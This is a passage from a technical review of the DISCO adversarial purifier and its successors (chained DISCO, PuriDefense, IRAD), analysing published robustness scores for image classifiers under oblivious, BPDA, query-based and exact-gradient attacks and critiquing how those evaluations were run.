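| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.26% | 85.56% |
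| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-28-10 | 72.07% | 67.93% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 67.98% | 60.88% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 72.64% | 68.20% |
| ImageNet | WideResNet-50-2 | 75.10% | 69.50% |

Three other teams have repeated the CIFAR-10 test and got nearly the same result. Cao, Li and colleagues (2023) measured 85.63% in *IRAD*, Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) measured 85.00% in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, and Chen and Lu (2025) measured 85.33% in *Diffusion or Non-Diffusion Adversarial Defenses*. The one large disagreement is on CIFAR-100, where Chen and Lu report 76.91%, nine points above the original figure. All three teams were proposing their own purifiers and had no reason to overstate DISCO's accuracy, so the oblivious score seems reliable as a measurement.

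The oblivious AutoAttack score is in effect a score against one variant of PGD, and DISCO was trained on images made with PGD. AutoAttack runs its four attacks in sequence, each only on the images where the earlier ones failed. On an undefended classifier, the first attack, PGD with an automatic step size, fools the model on nearly every image and leaves almost none for the other three. Ho and Vasconcelos also tested that kind of PGD separately, and DISCO kept 85.79% accuracy, practically the same as under the full set.

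DISCO needs little training data to reach these scores. When it was trained on 5,000 ImageNet pictures from 100 of the 1,000 classes, less than 0.5% of the training set, accuracy under oblivious AutoAttack was 59.84%. With 25,000 pictures from 500 classes, accuracy rose to 67.84%, almost as high as with the full 50,000.

### Cruder attacks do more damage

Ho and Vasconcelos also tried ten individual attacks, again computed without DISCO. The table shows six of their CIFAR-10 results beside those of a large adversarially trained classifier, for which the attacks were computed on the classifier itself.

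| Attack | DISCO | Adversarially trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| PGD with automatic step size | 85.79% | 69.46% |
| PGD | 82.99% | 69.93% |
| BIM (PGD without a random start) | 80.46% | 69.84% |
| FGSM from a random start | 70.10% | 78.04% |
| FGSM | 64.08% | 75.66% |
| MI-FGSM | 45.49% | 73.22% |

The adversarially trained classifier does better against one-step attacks than against PGD, as expected, whereas DISCO does worse. DISCO scores lowest against MI-FGSM, which adds momentum, so each step follows a running average of past gradients instead of the latest gradient alone. Momentum makes an attack less dependent on the details of one network. Attackers therefore use it to make images that also fool other models, which, from their point of view, include a classifier with DISCO in front of it.

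Cao and colleagues found the same weakness with three more attacks designed to transfer between models. On CIFAR-10, DISCO scored 50.51% under VMI-FGSM, 52.76% under VNI-FGSM and 65.91% under Admix. On ImageNet, it scored 52.98%, 52.76% and 42.74%, respectively. None of these attacks uses information about DISCO. An attacker who only suspects that a purifier is in place, and so chooses momentum over plain PGD, can cut DISCO's CIFAR-10 score nearly in half.

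Averaged over all ten attacks, DISCO leads the adversarially trained classifier by only two or three points on CIFAR-10. It leads by more than 20 points on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, because adversarial training is much less effective on those datasets. MI-FGSM is also the most effective of the ten attacks against DISCO on those two datasets. These averages don't compare the two kinds of defence on equal terms, since only the adversarially trained classifier faced attacks aimed at it.

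DISCO defends better against attacks with a budget on the ℓ₂ norm of the change (the square root of the summed squared pixel changes). It kept 88.47% accuracy under oblivious AutoAttack with an ℓ₂ budget of 0.5, even though it was trained on images from an attack with a per-pixel budget.

### Other classifiers and other datasets

Ho and Vasconcelos tested DISCO on CIFAR-10 with three classifiers under oblivious AutoAttack. Accuracy was 86.27% with a VGG16, 85.56% with the WideResNet and 76.03% with a ResNet-18. They describe the effect of the classifier as small, but accuracy was about ten points lower with the ResNet-18 than with the other two. This is odd, because the ResNet-18 supplied DISCO's training attacks. Yeh and colleagues got a similarly low figure with a ResNet-18, 73.13% under oblivious PGD, so the result is probably not a mistake. Neither team explains why DISCO does worse with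 this network.

The purifier also works on pictures unlike those in its training set. When Ho and Vasconcelos trained it with FGSM images, a version trained only on CIFAR-100 kept 86.16% on CIFAR-10, and one trained only on ImageNet kept 74.30%. The version trained on CIFAR-10 kept 77.13%, nine points less than the CIFAR-100 version. Chen and Lu tested transfer from small pictures to large ones, and a DISCO trained on CIFAR-10 kept 69.12% on ImageNet, against 70.44% for one trained on ImageNet.

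Diffusion purifiers transfer between datasets much less well than DISCO. In Chen and Lu's tests, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 89.45% to 69.00% when its generative model was trained on CIFAR-100 instead, while DISCO kept 87.44% after the same change.

Ho and Vasconcelos expected this kind of transfer because they thought attacks push all images off the manifold in similar ways. The results fit that argument if it is applied to small patches, since edges and textures look much the same in any photograph. But they fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that DISCO has learned to detect and subtract the texture PGD leaves behind, whatever the picture shows. If DISCO had instead learned what natural patches look like, it should work about as well against FGSM and MI-FGSM as against PGD on the same pictures, because all three attacks use the same budget. It works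 much less well against them, which favours the simpler explanation.

### An uneven comparison with RobustBench

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Ho and Vasconcelos compared DISCO with the leaderboard's entries and claimed the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 entry in their main table has a robust accuracy of 66.58%, and their supplement lists another with 71.28%.

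The DISCO paper copied its figures for adversarially trained classifiers from the leaderboard. There, the attacker computed gradients on the same model that was scored. DISCO's attacker computed them on the classifier alone, but the score was for DISCO and the classifier together. A comparable test of the leaderboard entries would attack an ordinary classifier and show the resulting images to the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained classifier would probably score not far below its clean accuracy, which is 92.23% for the entry with 66.58% accuracy under attack.

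Ho and Vasconcelos put DISCO in front of the adversarially trained classifier with 66.58% and attacked that classifier alone. The score rose to 70.71%, nearly 15 points less than DISCO achieved with an ordinary classifier. On ImageNet, DISCO raised an adversarially trained ResNet-50 from 34.96% to 50.60%, while an ordinary ResNet-50 with DISCO kept 68.20%. Fooling a robust classifier probably takes changes that DISCO cannot easily remove, whereas an ordinary one can be fooled by faint patterns that almost any processing disturbs. Even JPEG compression kept 50.73% on CIFAR-10 in the same oblivious test. These scores therefore seem a poor measure of security, since they would favour replacing a robust classifier with a fragile one.

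The comparison with DiffPure has the same flaw. Ho and Vasconcelos set DISCO's 85.56% against a published 70.64% for DiffPure, but the attack on DiffPure included the purifier. When Cao and colleagues tested both obliviously, DiffPure scored slightly higher, with 87.54% against 85.63%. The comparison with simpler purifiers is fair, because Ho and Vasconcelos tested all of them obliviously, and DISCO clearly did better. The runner-up, STL, which rebuilds an image from a small set of learned patterns, kept 67.92%.

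DISCO's design allows a proper RobustBench evaluation. The leaderboard's published rules, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, exclude models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop for each image, because such defences often hinder gradient attacks without adding much robustness. A single DISCO stage does neither, so anyone can combine it with a classifier and submit the pair as one model. For comparison, the two highest CIFAR-10 scores in the version of the leaderboard that Cao and colleagues printed in 2023 were 71.28% and 71.07%, both for models with over 93% clean accuracy.

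### BPDA against a differentiable network

Ho and Vasconcelos tested DISCO against an attacker who knows about it, and they acknowledge that it is more vulnerable in this setting. They used BPDA on CIFAR-10 with a VGG16 classifier and report that DISCO beat the best earlier purifier by 46.76 percentage points. That purifier's accuracy was less than half a per cent, so DISCO's was about 47%.

Yeh and colleagues reran this test on the whole CIFAR-10 test set and got 47.37%, with 88.38% clean accuracy. This confirms the original measurement, but they used the same kind of attack and classifier, so it doesn't show whether a better attack would succeed more often.

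Cao and colleagues ran BPDA against the released DISCO models with other classifiers and obtained much lower scores of 22.60% on CIFAR-10, 16.90% on CIFAR-100 and 0.34% on ImageNet. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was a WideResNet-28-10. The difference from 47% may come from the classifier or from the attack's settings, but too few details were published to tell which. In the same CIFAR-10 test, a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, scored 25.12%, slightly better than DISCO.

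BPDA is a strange choice for attacking DISCO, because every operation in this purifier has a usable derivative. Training already computes gradients through all of its layers. The step that looks up the nearest feature vector depends on a pixel's position, not its colour, so it doesn't block the gradient either. Ho and Vasconcelos justify BPDA on the grounds that it is known to be effective against transformation-based defences. That is true of the group as a whole, but an attacker can compute DISCO's exact gradient and so doesn't need an approximation.

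To see what the approximation costs the attacker, let J be the matrix that records how much each colour value in DISCO's output changes when each value in its input changes. By the chain rule, the exact gradient of the loss is

∇L(f(g(z))) = Jᵀ · (∇L(f) evaluated at the purified picture g(z))

The simplest form of BPDA replaces J with the identity matrix, as if DISCO returned its input unchanged. But DISCO is trained to cancel the changes that an attack on the classifier would make, so J differs most from the identity in those directions.

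Suppose DISCO removes 90% of any change in fine texture and 10% of any change in smooth shading. At the purified picture, the classifier's loss rises by 1.0 per unit of texture and 0.4 per unit of shading. BPDA uses these two rates as its gradient, so a step of length 1 moves 0.93 in texture and 0.37 in shading, and the loss rises by 0.93 × 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.37 × 0.9 × 0.4 ≈ 0.23. The exact gradient includes the purifier's effect and is (0.1 × 1.0, 0.9 × 0.4) = (0.10, 0.36). A step of the same length in that direction mostly changes shading and raises the loss by 0.37, about 65% more. Over many steps, BPDA keeps using most of its perturbation budget on changes that DISCO mostly removes.

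Ho and Vasconcelos report no attack that uses exact gradients through both DISCO and the classifier, either in the paper or in its supplement. They ran AutoAttack on the classifier alone and used the BPDA implementation from the AdverTorch library. Yet their argument that attacking DISCO takes a lot of computing resources assumes an attacker who computes gradients through both networks. The plain PGD attack that had defeated HGD was also a clear precedent for such a test.

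### Attacks that only see the outputs

In *PuriDefense*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2024) ran five query attacks on DISCO, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 2,000 ImageNet images. They used the official DISCO weights trained on PGD images and added no randomness. Three of the attacks use the score for each class: Square Attack, SimBA (which also tries random changes) and NES (which estimates a gradient from the scores of many slightly altered images). The Boundary attack and HopSkipJump use only the final label.

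The table shows accuracy after 2,500 queries per image. SimBA and the Boundary attack had ℓ₂ budgets (1.0 on CIFAR-10 and 5.0 on ImageNet), and the other attacks had the usual per-pixel budgets. "AT" stands for an adversarially trained classifier without a purifier.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, undefended | CIFAR-10, DISCO | CIFAR-10, AT | ImageNet, undefended | ImageNet, DISCO | ImageNet, AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
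| No attack | 94.8% | 86.3% | 85.5% | 76.5% | 67.7% | 57.5% |
| NES | 11.9% | 34.7% | 78.8% | 61.2% | 60.9% | 51.1% |
| SimBA | 3.0% | 15.7% | 74.9% | 50.8% | 25.7% | 50.7% |
| Square Attack | 0.9% | 2.1% | 67.3% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 46.8% |
| Boundary | 60.0% | 66.0% | 84.2% | 64.9% | 63.3% | 57.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 72.6% | 81.7% | 84.0% | 66.0% | 64.6% | 57.3% |

Square Attack reduces DISCO's accuracy to 2.1% on CIFAR-10 and 5.1% on ImageNet, about the same as with no defence. The adversarially trained classifiers keep 67.3% and 46.8%. DISCO's 81.7% on CIFAR-10 under HopSkipJump is weak evidence of robustness, because that attack hardly works on anything in this test. Even the undefended classifier keeps 72.6%, although Square Attack finds adversarial versions of nearly all the same images within the same perturbation budget. HopSkipJump starts from a heavily altered image that already has the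 wrong label and gradually moves it closer to the original, and 2,500 queries were evidently too few to bring most images within the budget.

After only 200 queries of Square Attack on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 21.0% with DISCO and 26.6% for the undefended classifier. Guo and colleagues conclude that a purifier without randomness can make a system easier to attack. The effect is small here, because DISCO classified fewer images correctly before the attack, and the attack caused errors on 76% of those, compared with 72% for the undefended classifier. Their best evidence, which they do not discuss, is that adding DISCO lowers accuracy under SimBA on ImageNet from 50.8% to 25.7%.

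Guo and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason, based on a bound on the number of queries that a gradient-estimating attack needs before the gradient is small. With a single fixed purifier, the bound contains the factor L⁵, where L limits how strongly the purifier can magnify a change in its input. A purifier that shrinks changes to 80% of their size would have L = 0.8 and L⁵ ≈ 0.33, so the bound would fall by two thirds. They take this to mean that the attack succeeds sooner.

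That doesn't follow, because a small gradient is not the same as a wrong label. A purifier that turned every picture into the same grey square would make the gradient zero from the start, and no attack could change the label. They argue more convincingly that because the purifier is fixed, each query gets a reliable answer, so a random change that lowers the score of the true class really has helped the attacker.

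The shape of the changes may matter as well. Square Attack alters whole square regions of the image by a constant amount, which looks unlike the fine-grained pattern that PGD produces and DISCO has learned to remove. It also selects changes by their effect after purification, so it discards those that DISCO removes.

These results call for some caution because Guo and colleagues were proposing a rival defence, which adds randomness to purifiers of the same kind. Their copy of DISCO also had a clean accuracy three points lower on CIFAR-10 and five points lower on ImageNet than its inventors measured, which is more than one would expect from testing on fewer images. But a difference of that size could not explain a fall to 2.1%.

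The query results also show that the BPDA scores are too high. On a WideResNet-28-10, BPDA left accuracy at 22.60% with full knowledge of the system, while Square Attack left it at 2.1% using only the outputs. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack outperforming a white-box one as a warning sign of obfuscated gradients. Here, though, the useful gradients were available, but the simplest form of BPDA discards the part that comes from DISCO.

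### AutoAttack on the whole system

Cao and colleagues treated DISCO and the classifier as one model and ran AutoAttack on it. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0%, compared with 85.63% in the oblivious version of the test. Clean accuracy was unchanged at 89.25%.

They give few details of this experiment. For a related comparison that includes the same DISCO result, they used only 350 randomly chosen test images because diffusion purifiers are so slow. If DISCO's score of zero also comes from those 350 images, its true robust accuracy under this attack is very probably below 1%. At a true rate of 0.9%, the chance of finding no robust image among 350 would be 0.991³⁵⁰ ≈ 4%. They also don't say how they obtained the gradients, but standard software differentiates through a network like DISCO automatically. A flaw in the gradients would in any case have weakened the attack, and a stronger attack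 could not have lowered a score of zero.

Like the other outside testers, Cao and colleagues were promoting a competing purifier, IRAD, which builds on DISCO's local implicit function. But they report that IRAD also fell to 0% in this test. That result and a separate team's query attacks make it less likely that Cao and colleagues attacked DISCO unfairly.

The attack that used exact gradients on a single DISCO stage came from a team with a rival purifier, and no other such attack seems to have appeared by the end of 2026. The result would be easy to check because the code and trained weights are public.

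Keeping DISCO's weights secret would rule out the exact attack, but a substitute would take only modest training. An attacker can make 50,000 training pairs with PGD, train a substitute DISCO on them, compute exact gradients through it and a similar classifier, and try the resulting images on the real system. Substitutes of this kind cut LINAC's accuracy by more than half, even though LINAC had a private key. Nobody appears to have published the same test for DISCO, but MI-FGSM already lowers its accuracy to 45.49% without a substitute purifier.

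## Chained, randomised and resampling purifiers

A single DISCO stage is a fixed, differentiable function, so an attacker can use its gradients or query it many times and get consistent outputs. Three later designs keep DISCO's pixel predictor and are meant to make it harder to attack. One runs the predictor several times in a row, PuriDefense switches at random between several predictors, and IRAD samples the image at points between the original pixels. Budgets are again 8/255 on the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 on ImageNet unless stated otherwise.

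### Running DISCO several times

In a chain of K stages, each DISCO network takes the previous one's output as its input. The stages are identical, so the defender trains one network and reuses it. Ho and Vasconcelos tested these chains on CIFAR-10 against the BPDA attack, using a VGG16 classifier. Accuracy rose from about 47% with one stage to 52% with two and 57.77% with five, where it levelled off.

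The rise may be due more to BPDA than to the chain. BPDA assumes that the purifier returns its input unchanged, which becomes less accurate with every stage. The purifier in the earlier example removes 90% of any change in fine texture and 10% of any change in smooth shading, so five passes leave 0.001% of the texture change and 59% of the shading change. At the purified picture, the loss still rises by 1.0 per unit of texture and 0.4 per unit of shading, so a BPDA step of length 1 still goes mostly into texture. That step raises the loss by 0.09, compared with 0.23 for one stage. A step of the same length along the exact gradient raises it by 0.24, compared with 0.37 for one stage. In this example, the extra stages reduce the loss increase per step by 61% for BPDA but only 37% for the exact attack, so a BPDA score overstates their benefit.

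### What an attack on the chain costs

Ho and Vasconcelos also argue that chaining makes attacks expensive. Let N_d be the number of parameters in one DISCO stage and N_c the number in the classifier. They take memory use to be proportional to the parameters through which someone has to compute gradients:

- training the defence: O(N_d), however many stages the chain has
- attacking the classifier alone: O(N_c)
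- attacking the classifier and K stages: O(N_c + K·N_d)

The attacker's cost divided by the defender's is then K + N_c/N_d, which grows with every stage.

Even on these terms, chaining adds little. A WideResNet-28-10 has about 36.5 million parameters and a DISCO stage has 1.6 million. The attacker's total is 38.1 million with one stage and 44.5 million with five, an increase of 17%. Most of the supposed imbalance comes from the classifier, which the attacker would have to differentiate through even without DISCO.

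The stored layer outputs take up far more memory than DISCO's parameters. For a 224 × 224 picture, the layers of one DISCO stage produce about 180 million numbers, which take up 0.7 GB at four bytes each. Five stages need about 3.7 GB. An implementation that makes LIIF's four predictions per pixel needs around 8.5 GB. Both fit on the 12 GB graphics card that Ho and Vasconcelos used. On CIFAR, where pictures have 49 times fewer pixels, five stages need less than 0.2 GB either way.

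An attacker who does run short of memory can use gradient checkpointing, which recomputes layer outputs instead of storing them. On a chain it works like this:

1. Run the picture through all K stages and keep only the image that enters each stage, which takes 0.6 MB per image on ImageNet.
2. Compute the gradient through the classifier.
3. Run the last stage again from its stored input, this time keeping its layer outputs, and compute the gradient through it.
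4. Discard those outputs and do the same for the stage before, until the gradient reaches the original picture.

The memory needed is now roughly that of one stage or of the classifier, whichever is larger, and hardly depends on K. The gradient is exact, but computing it requires one more forward pass through each stage. A backward pass takes about twice as long as a forward one, so each attack step takes about a third longer.

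Researchers already do this with chains much longer than DISCO's five stages. Diffusion purifiers apply a large network dozens or hundreds of times, and *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) puts the memory for five denoising steps of a 2 GB model at up to 25 GB. *DiffAttack* (2023) compares two ways of computing gradients through these purifiers on CIFAR-10. Storing all intermediate results ran out of memory before 30 steps, whereas recomputing them segment by segment used almost constant memory up to 1,000 steps, with comparable running time. *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (2026) combines checkpointing with PGD for the same purpose, and notes that many researchers had avoided full-gradient attacks on iterative purifiers because of memory limits.

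Checkpointing doesn't save time, and time grows with K. Ho and Vasconcelos measured 0.251 seconds to purify an ImageNet picture with five stages, compared with 0.027 seconds for one. An exact attack step takes about as long as four forward passes, so 100 steps through five stages would take roughly 100 seconds on their hardware. That would hardly deter an attacker, although Yeh and colleagues also count on attack time in their own defence. The defender has to run the four extra stages on every picture, attacked or not, which adds 224 seconds per thousand pictures, more than twice the time needed to attack one of them.

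Other attacks avoid this memory use. BPDA in its simplest form computes no gradients through DISCO, so the attack behind the 57.77% figure needed only O(N_c) memory. A query attack needs no gradients, and against an online service the defender's machines run the purifier. With five stages, 2,500 queries on one ImageNet picture would use over ten minutes of the defender's computing time. Square Attack had already reduced a single stage's accuracy to almost zero, and a chain of fixed stages gives equally consistent outputs.

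### Hiding the number of stages

The defender can also choose the number of stages, K, at random for each image, so that the attacker has to guess it. When Ho and Vasconcelos ran BPDA against two stages, accuracy was 52% if the defender used two, 55.3% if it used one and 59.8% if it used three. A wrong guess weakens the attack. When the defender used one stage, accuracy was about eight points higher under an attack designed for two stages than under one designed for a single stage.

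The defender gains less than these figures suggest. If K is one, two or three with equal probability and the attacker always guesses two, the average accuracy is (55.3 + 52 + 59.8)/3 = 55.7%. Using five stages gave a higher accuracy, 57.77%, even though the attacker knew about them.

An attacker also doesn't have to guess K, because one pass through three stages produces the outputs after one, two and three stages. The attacker can feed all three outputs to the classifier, average the losses and follow the gradient of the average. This is EOT with only three possibilities, so it needs no sampling, just two more passes through the classifier. Ho and Vasconcelos tested only attacks that assume a single value of K.

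### PuriDefense: a random purifier for each patch

Guo and colleagues designed PuriDefense for online services, where attackers can submit images and see the outputs but cannot access the model itself. Its purifiers are simplified DISCO networks. The researchers removed the coordinate inputs and LIIF's averaging of four predictions because each output pixel corresponds to exactly one input pixel. This made the network four times as fast.

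To get a varied set of purifiers, PuriDefense combined three training attacks (PGD, FGSM and BIM), two encoders (EDSR and RCAN, another network for enlarging images) and two feature sizes. This gave 12 purifiers per dataset, although the paper lists only six as part of PuriDefense. Training used the same L1 loss as DISCO and, on ImageNet, only ten images per class.

PuriDefense cuts each image into patches and encodes each patch with a single, randomly chosen purifier. It then joins the features from all patches and predicts the clean colours from them. With six purifiers and a 3 × 3 grid of patches, there are 6⁹, or about 10 million, possible assignments. An ensemble that runs every purifier on the whole image takes longer with each one added, but PuriDefense processes each patch only once. Guo and colleagues found that its running time stayed constant from one to ten purifiers.

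The randomness is meant to confuse attackers who compare the model's outputs before and after changing an image. Suppose a small change lowers the true class's lead from 0.500 to 0.495. If switching purifiers moves the lead by up to 0.020 either way, the attacker may see a lead of 0.515 and discard a change that helped.

### What the convergence theorems prove

Guo and colleagues support this idea with two theorems. The first concerns attacks that estimate a gradient from queries. The attacker adds random noise u, scaled by a small number μ, and compares the lead before and after:

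G = u · [ h(m₁(x + μu)) − h(m₂(x)) ] / μ

Here h is the true class's lead over the best other class, and m₁ and m₂ are the purifiers that happen to process the two queries. Let ν be the largest distance between the outputs of any two purifiers on the same picture, L the most by which a purifier can magnify a change in its input, and L_h the same for h. The picture has d colour values, R is the size of the budget, and s is a tolerance that limits how large μ may be. The theorem bounds the number of queries after which the average squared gradient is at most of order δ:

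Q = O( L_h⁵ · R · d² · L³ · γ / (s · δ²) ), where γ = 4ν²/μ² + 4νL√d/μ + L²d

The more the purifiers disagree, the more queries are needed before the theorem guarantees that the attack has settled. For a CIFAR image, d is 3,072. Setting L = 1 and ν = 0.5 corresponds to purifiers that differ by about 2/255 per colour value. In that case, γ is 363 times as large as for a single purifier when μ = 0.001, but only 8 times as large when μ = 0.01. An attacker can therefore avoid much of the penalty by probing with larger changes, although this makes the estimate coarser.

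This is an upper bound, meaning that the attack needs at most this many queries, up to a constant factor. Raising the bound doesn't prove that the attack needs more. Showing that PuriDefense slows attackers down would require a lower bound, a number of queries below which no attack of this kind can succeed. Guo and colleagues call their result a lower bound on the expected number of queries, but the proof only shows that this many are enough.

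The theorem also does not show whether the picture has an adversarial version within the budget, and Guo and colleagues accept that adversarial points persist. They add that the estimate G is unbiased, so on average it matches the gradient of the mean over all purifiers. An attacker can therefore remove the effect of the randomness by averaging enough queries.

Guo and colleagues' second theorem covers random searches such as Square Attack. Let H be the real change in the lead when the attacker tries a perturbation. The probability that random purifiers make the attacker see the wrong sign of H is at most 2νL_h/|H|. This too is an upper bound, so a value of 0.4 means the defence misleads the attacker at most 40% of the time and possibly never. Guo and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the defence ensures robustness against such attacks.

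Both theorems depend on ν. According to the paper, its authors cannot measure ν directly and associate it intuitively with the number of purifiers. One can estimate it by running two purifiers on the same pictures and comparing the outputs. Adding purifiers can raise ν but never lower it, and adding near-copies leaves it unchanged. Randomness also conflicts with the purifiers' purpose. They all aim at the same clean picture, so the system becomes less random as they improve. For example, two purifiers that each come within a distance of 0.2 of that picture can differ by at most 0.4.

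### PuriDefense under query attacks

The experiments are better evidence than the theorems. Guo and colleagues ran the same five query attacks as on DISCO, with 2,500 queries per picture. The table shows the two most damaging attacks, with two other defences for comparison. "Random noise" means adding Gaussian noise to each picture without a purifier.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, SimBA | CIFAR-10, Square Attack | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, SimBA | ImageNet, Square Attack |
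|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 77.1% | 66.0% | 60.5% | 64.7% | 58.3% | 60.1% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 74.9% | 67.3% | 57.5% | 50.7% | 46.8% |
| PuriDefense | 84.1% | 74.4% | 67.8% | 66.7% | 61.3% | 59.1% |
| PuriDefense with adversarial training | 84.6% | 80.6% | 78.7% | 57.8% | 53.5% | 53.2% |

Under Square Attack on CIFAR-10, PuriDefense reaches 67.8% accuracy, compared with 2.1% for a single DISCO stage. Random noise accounts for most of this improvement. The attack lowers accuracy by 16.6 points with noise alone and by 16.3 with PuriDefense. On ImageNet, noise alone does slightly better than PuriDefense under attack. The purifiers' main advantage over noise seems to be higher accuracy on clean images, by seven points on CIFAR-10 and two on ImageNet.

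None of the five attacks sends the same image repeatedly to average out the randomness. NES comes closest, because it averages over 100 noisy copies for each gradient estimate, but this limits it to about 25 steps in 2,500 queries. A Square Attack that repeated each query ten times could still try 250 changes. If the repeats cancelled most of the randomness, the result might be close to that for single-stage DISCO, which 200 changes brought down to 21.0%. But ten repeats reduce the random variation only by a factor of about three, so the actual figure might be considerably higher than 21.0%. An attacker could also use more than 2,500 queries.

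Guo and colleagues did not test PuriDefense against attacks that use its gradients, with or without EOT. This fits their threat model, in which the attacker never sees the purifiers, but the scores don't measure robustness against an attacker who has obtained the weights or trained similar purifiers. Each purifier is an ordinary differentiable network, so such an attacker could handle the random assignments with EOT, the method that defeated random resizing and padding.

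They also tried the Boundary attack on Google's commercial image-labelling service, using one photograph of a dog. Without PuriDefense, the attack produced an almost unchanged picture after 2,500 queries, and "dog" was no longer among its top five labels. With PuriDefense in front of the service, the attack found no such picture. This is weak evidence because it comes from a single photograph, and the Boundary attack had hardly lowered PuriDefense's accuracy in the main experiments either.

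### IRAD: sampling between the pixels

IRAD, a purifier by Cao and colleagues, imitates photographing the same scene again with a slightly unsteady hand. The object stays recognisable but the pixels fall in slightly different places, so an attack tuned to the old pixels might stop working.

Cao and colleagues first tried this on CIFAR-10 with simple methods, against oblivious AutoAttack. They shifted every sampling point by 1.5 pixels along both axes and computed its colour by bilinear interpolation, a weighted average of the four surrounding pixels. Robust accuracy rose from 0% to 42.30%, and clean accuracy fell from 94.77% to 85.24%. When they used the colour of the nearest pixel instead, robust accuracy was only 0.93%. A 1.5-pixel shift puts each sampling point midway between four pixels, so bilinear interpolation weights them equally and blurs the picture. The blur seems to provide the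 protection, since shifting the picture without blurring it barely raises robust accuracy.

IRAD replaces both the interpolation and the fixed shift with trained networks:

1. An encoder of the EDSR type computes features for every pixel, as in DISCO.
2. A small network called SampleNet takes each pixel's features and position and predicts a shift.
3. A colour network predicts the colour at the shifted point from the features around it.
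4. The classifier receives the resulting picture.

For the pixel in row 10, column 20, SampleNet might return a shift of (0.3, −0.4). IRAD then fills that pixel with the colour it predicts for row 10.3, column 19.6. Unlike in DISCO with equal input and output sizes, the relative position is not always zero, so the coordinates affect the predicted colour.

The encoder and colour network come first in training. Cao and colleagues compared five tasks for this step on CIFAR-10:

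| Training task | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (oblivious AutoAttack) |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduce a clean picture | 93.09% | 0.10% |
| Enlarge a small picture | 93.05% | 0.20% |
| Fill in missing parts | 93.06% | 0.16% |
| Remove Gaussian noise | 89.75% | 24.40% |
| Remove PGD changes | 89.59% | 76.69% |

A continuous image representation offers no protection by itself. The network must also be trained on adversarial images, as results for the LIIF baseline in the DISCO paper had already suggested. Training it on random noise instead gives less than a third of the benefit.

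Cao and colleagues then freeze these two networks and train SampleNet. According to the paper's appendix, the loss is cross-entropy on the classifier's predictions for clean and attacked images. SampleNet is therefore trained to help the classifier choose the right label rather than to restore the original pixels, much as HGD was with its loss on the classifier's late layers. Adding SampleNet raised robust accuracy from 84.60% to 89.72% and clean accuracy from 89.71% to 91.70%. The 84.60% is for IRAD without shifts, and the paper doesn't explain why it is eight points above the last row of the table, which appears to describe the same arrangement. Random shifts of up to 1.5 pixels lowered robust accuracy to 77.90%, so resampling helps only when the shifts are learned. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from resampling and how much from training with labels, which DISCO did not use.

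SampleNet also worked when plain bilinear interpolation replaced the colour network. This version kept 79.20% robust accuracy and 92.61% clean accuracy, although every output colour was just an average of attacked pixels. This is further evidence that slight changes are enough to disturb an oblivious attack.

### IRAD's scores from 89.72% to zero

When attackers ignore the purifier, IRAD is more accurate than DISCO under AutoAttack, by about four points on both CIFAR datasets and three points on ImageNet. The gap is largest against MI-FGSM, the attack that lowers DISCO's accuracy most on CIFAR-10, where Cao and colleagues measured 82.51% accuracy for IRAD and 45.40% for DISCO.

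IRAD classified more images correctly under FGSM than with no attack, at 74.50% versus 72.14% on ImageNet and 92.11% versus 91.70% on CIFAR-10. These scores are suspicious because an attack should not make classification easier. One possible explanation is that FGSM computes its change from the true label, so the change carries information about that label. A module trained on attacked images and their labels could learn to use this information.

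The adaptive results depend entirely on the method:

| Test set | Oblivious AutoAttack | BPDA | AutoAttack on the whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.72% | 74.32% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.49% | 62.78% | not reported |
| ImageNet | 71.60% | 71.12% | not reported |

On ImageNet, BPDA with knowledge of the purifier did barely more damage than an attack that ignored the purifier, which suggests that BPDA failed. The last column confirms this on CIFAR-10, where IRAD scored 74.32% under BPDA but 0% under AutoAttack with the same budget. BPDA probably works poorly against IRAD because it assigns the gradient at each output pixel to the input pixel in the same place, although the colour came from somewhere else. Chained DISCO's 57.77% was also measured with BPDA, and no attack with exact gradients has confirmed it.

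Cao and colleagues respond by putting a shortened diffusion purifier in front of IRAD. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure with 20 denoising steps had 8.01% accuracy when AutoAttack targeted the whole system. Adding IRAD raised this to 74.05%, about the same as the 75.12% DiffPure reached with 100 steps, and purification took a fifth of the time. With 40 steps, adding IRAD raised accuracy from 59.42% to 86.00%.

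IRAD has no robustness of its own, so it is strange that adding it gains 66 points. It may remove what is left of the attack after the diffusion steps have disturbed it. But DiffPure is random, and Lee and Kim found its accuracy about 17 points lower under PGD with EOT than under AutoAttack. No one has yet run that stronger test on the combination with gradients through both modules, so 74.05% is best read as a loose upper bound. The scores also come from only 350 images, which makes the 74.05% uncertain by about five points either way.

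### Attacks that carry over between purifiers

Hiding the number of stages and using random patches both rely on attacks against one version of the purifier often failing against another. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests a similar assumption on other purifiers. Its attack runs PGD with EOT through one substitute, a diffusion purifier with only three denoising steps, then uses the resulting images against systems with different purifiers. The attacker gets no gradients or outputs from those systems.

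On 500 ImageNet-style pictures with a budget of 4/255, this attack succeeded 79.5% of the time on average against the eight purifiers, ranging from 58.0% for one diffusion method to 96.2% for a Gaussian filter. Including a classifier with no purifier raises the average to 80.4%. Against JPEG compression, the attack succeeded on 82.2% of the pictures. Success depended heavily on the substitute used to compute the attack. Attacks computed through a simple mean filter fooled DiffPure 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for the short diffusion purifier.

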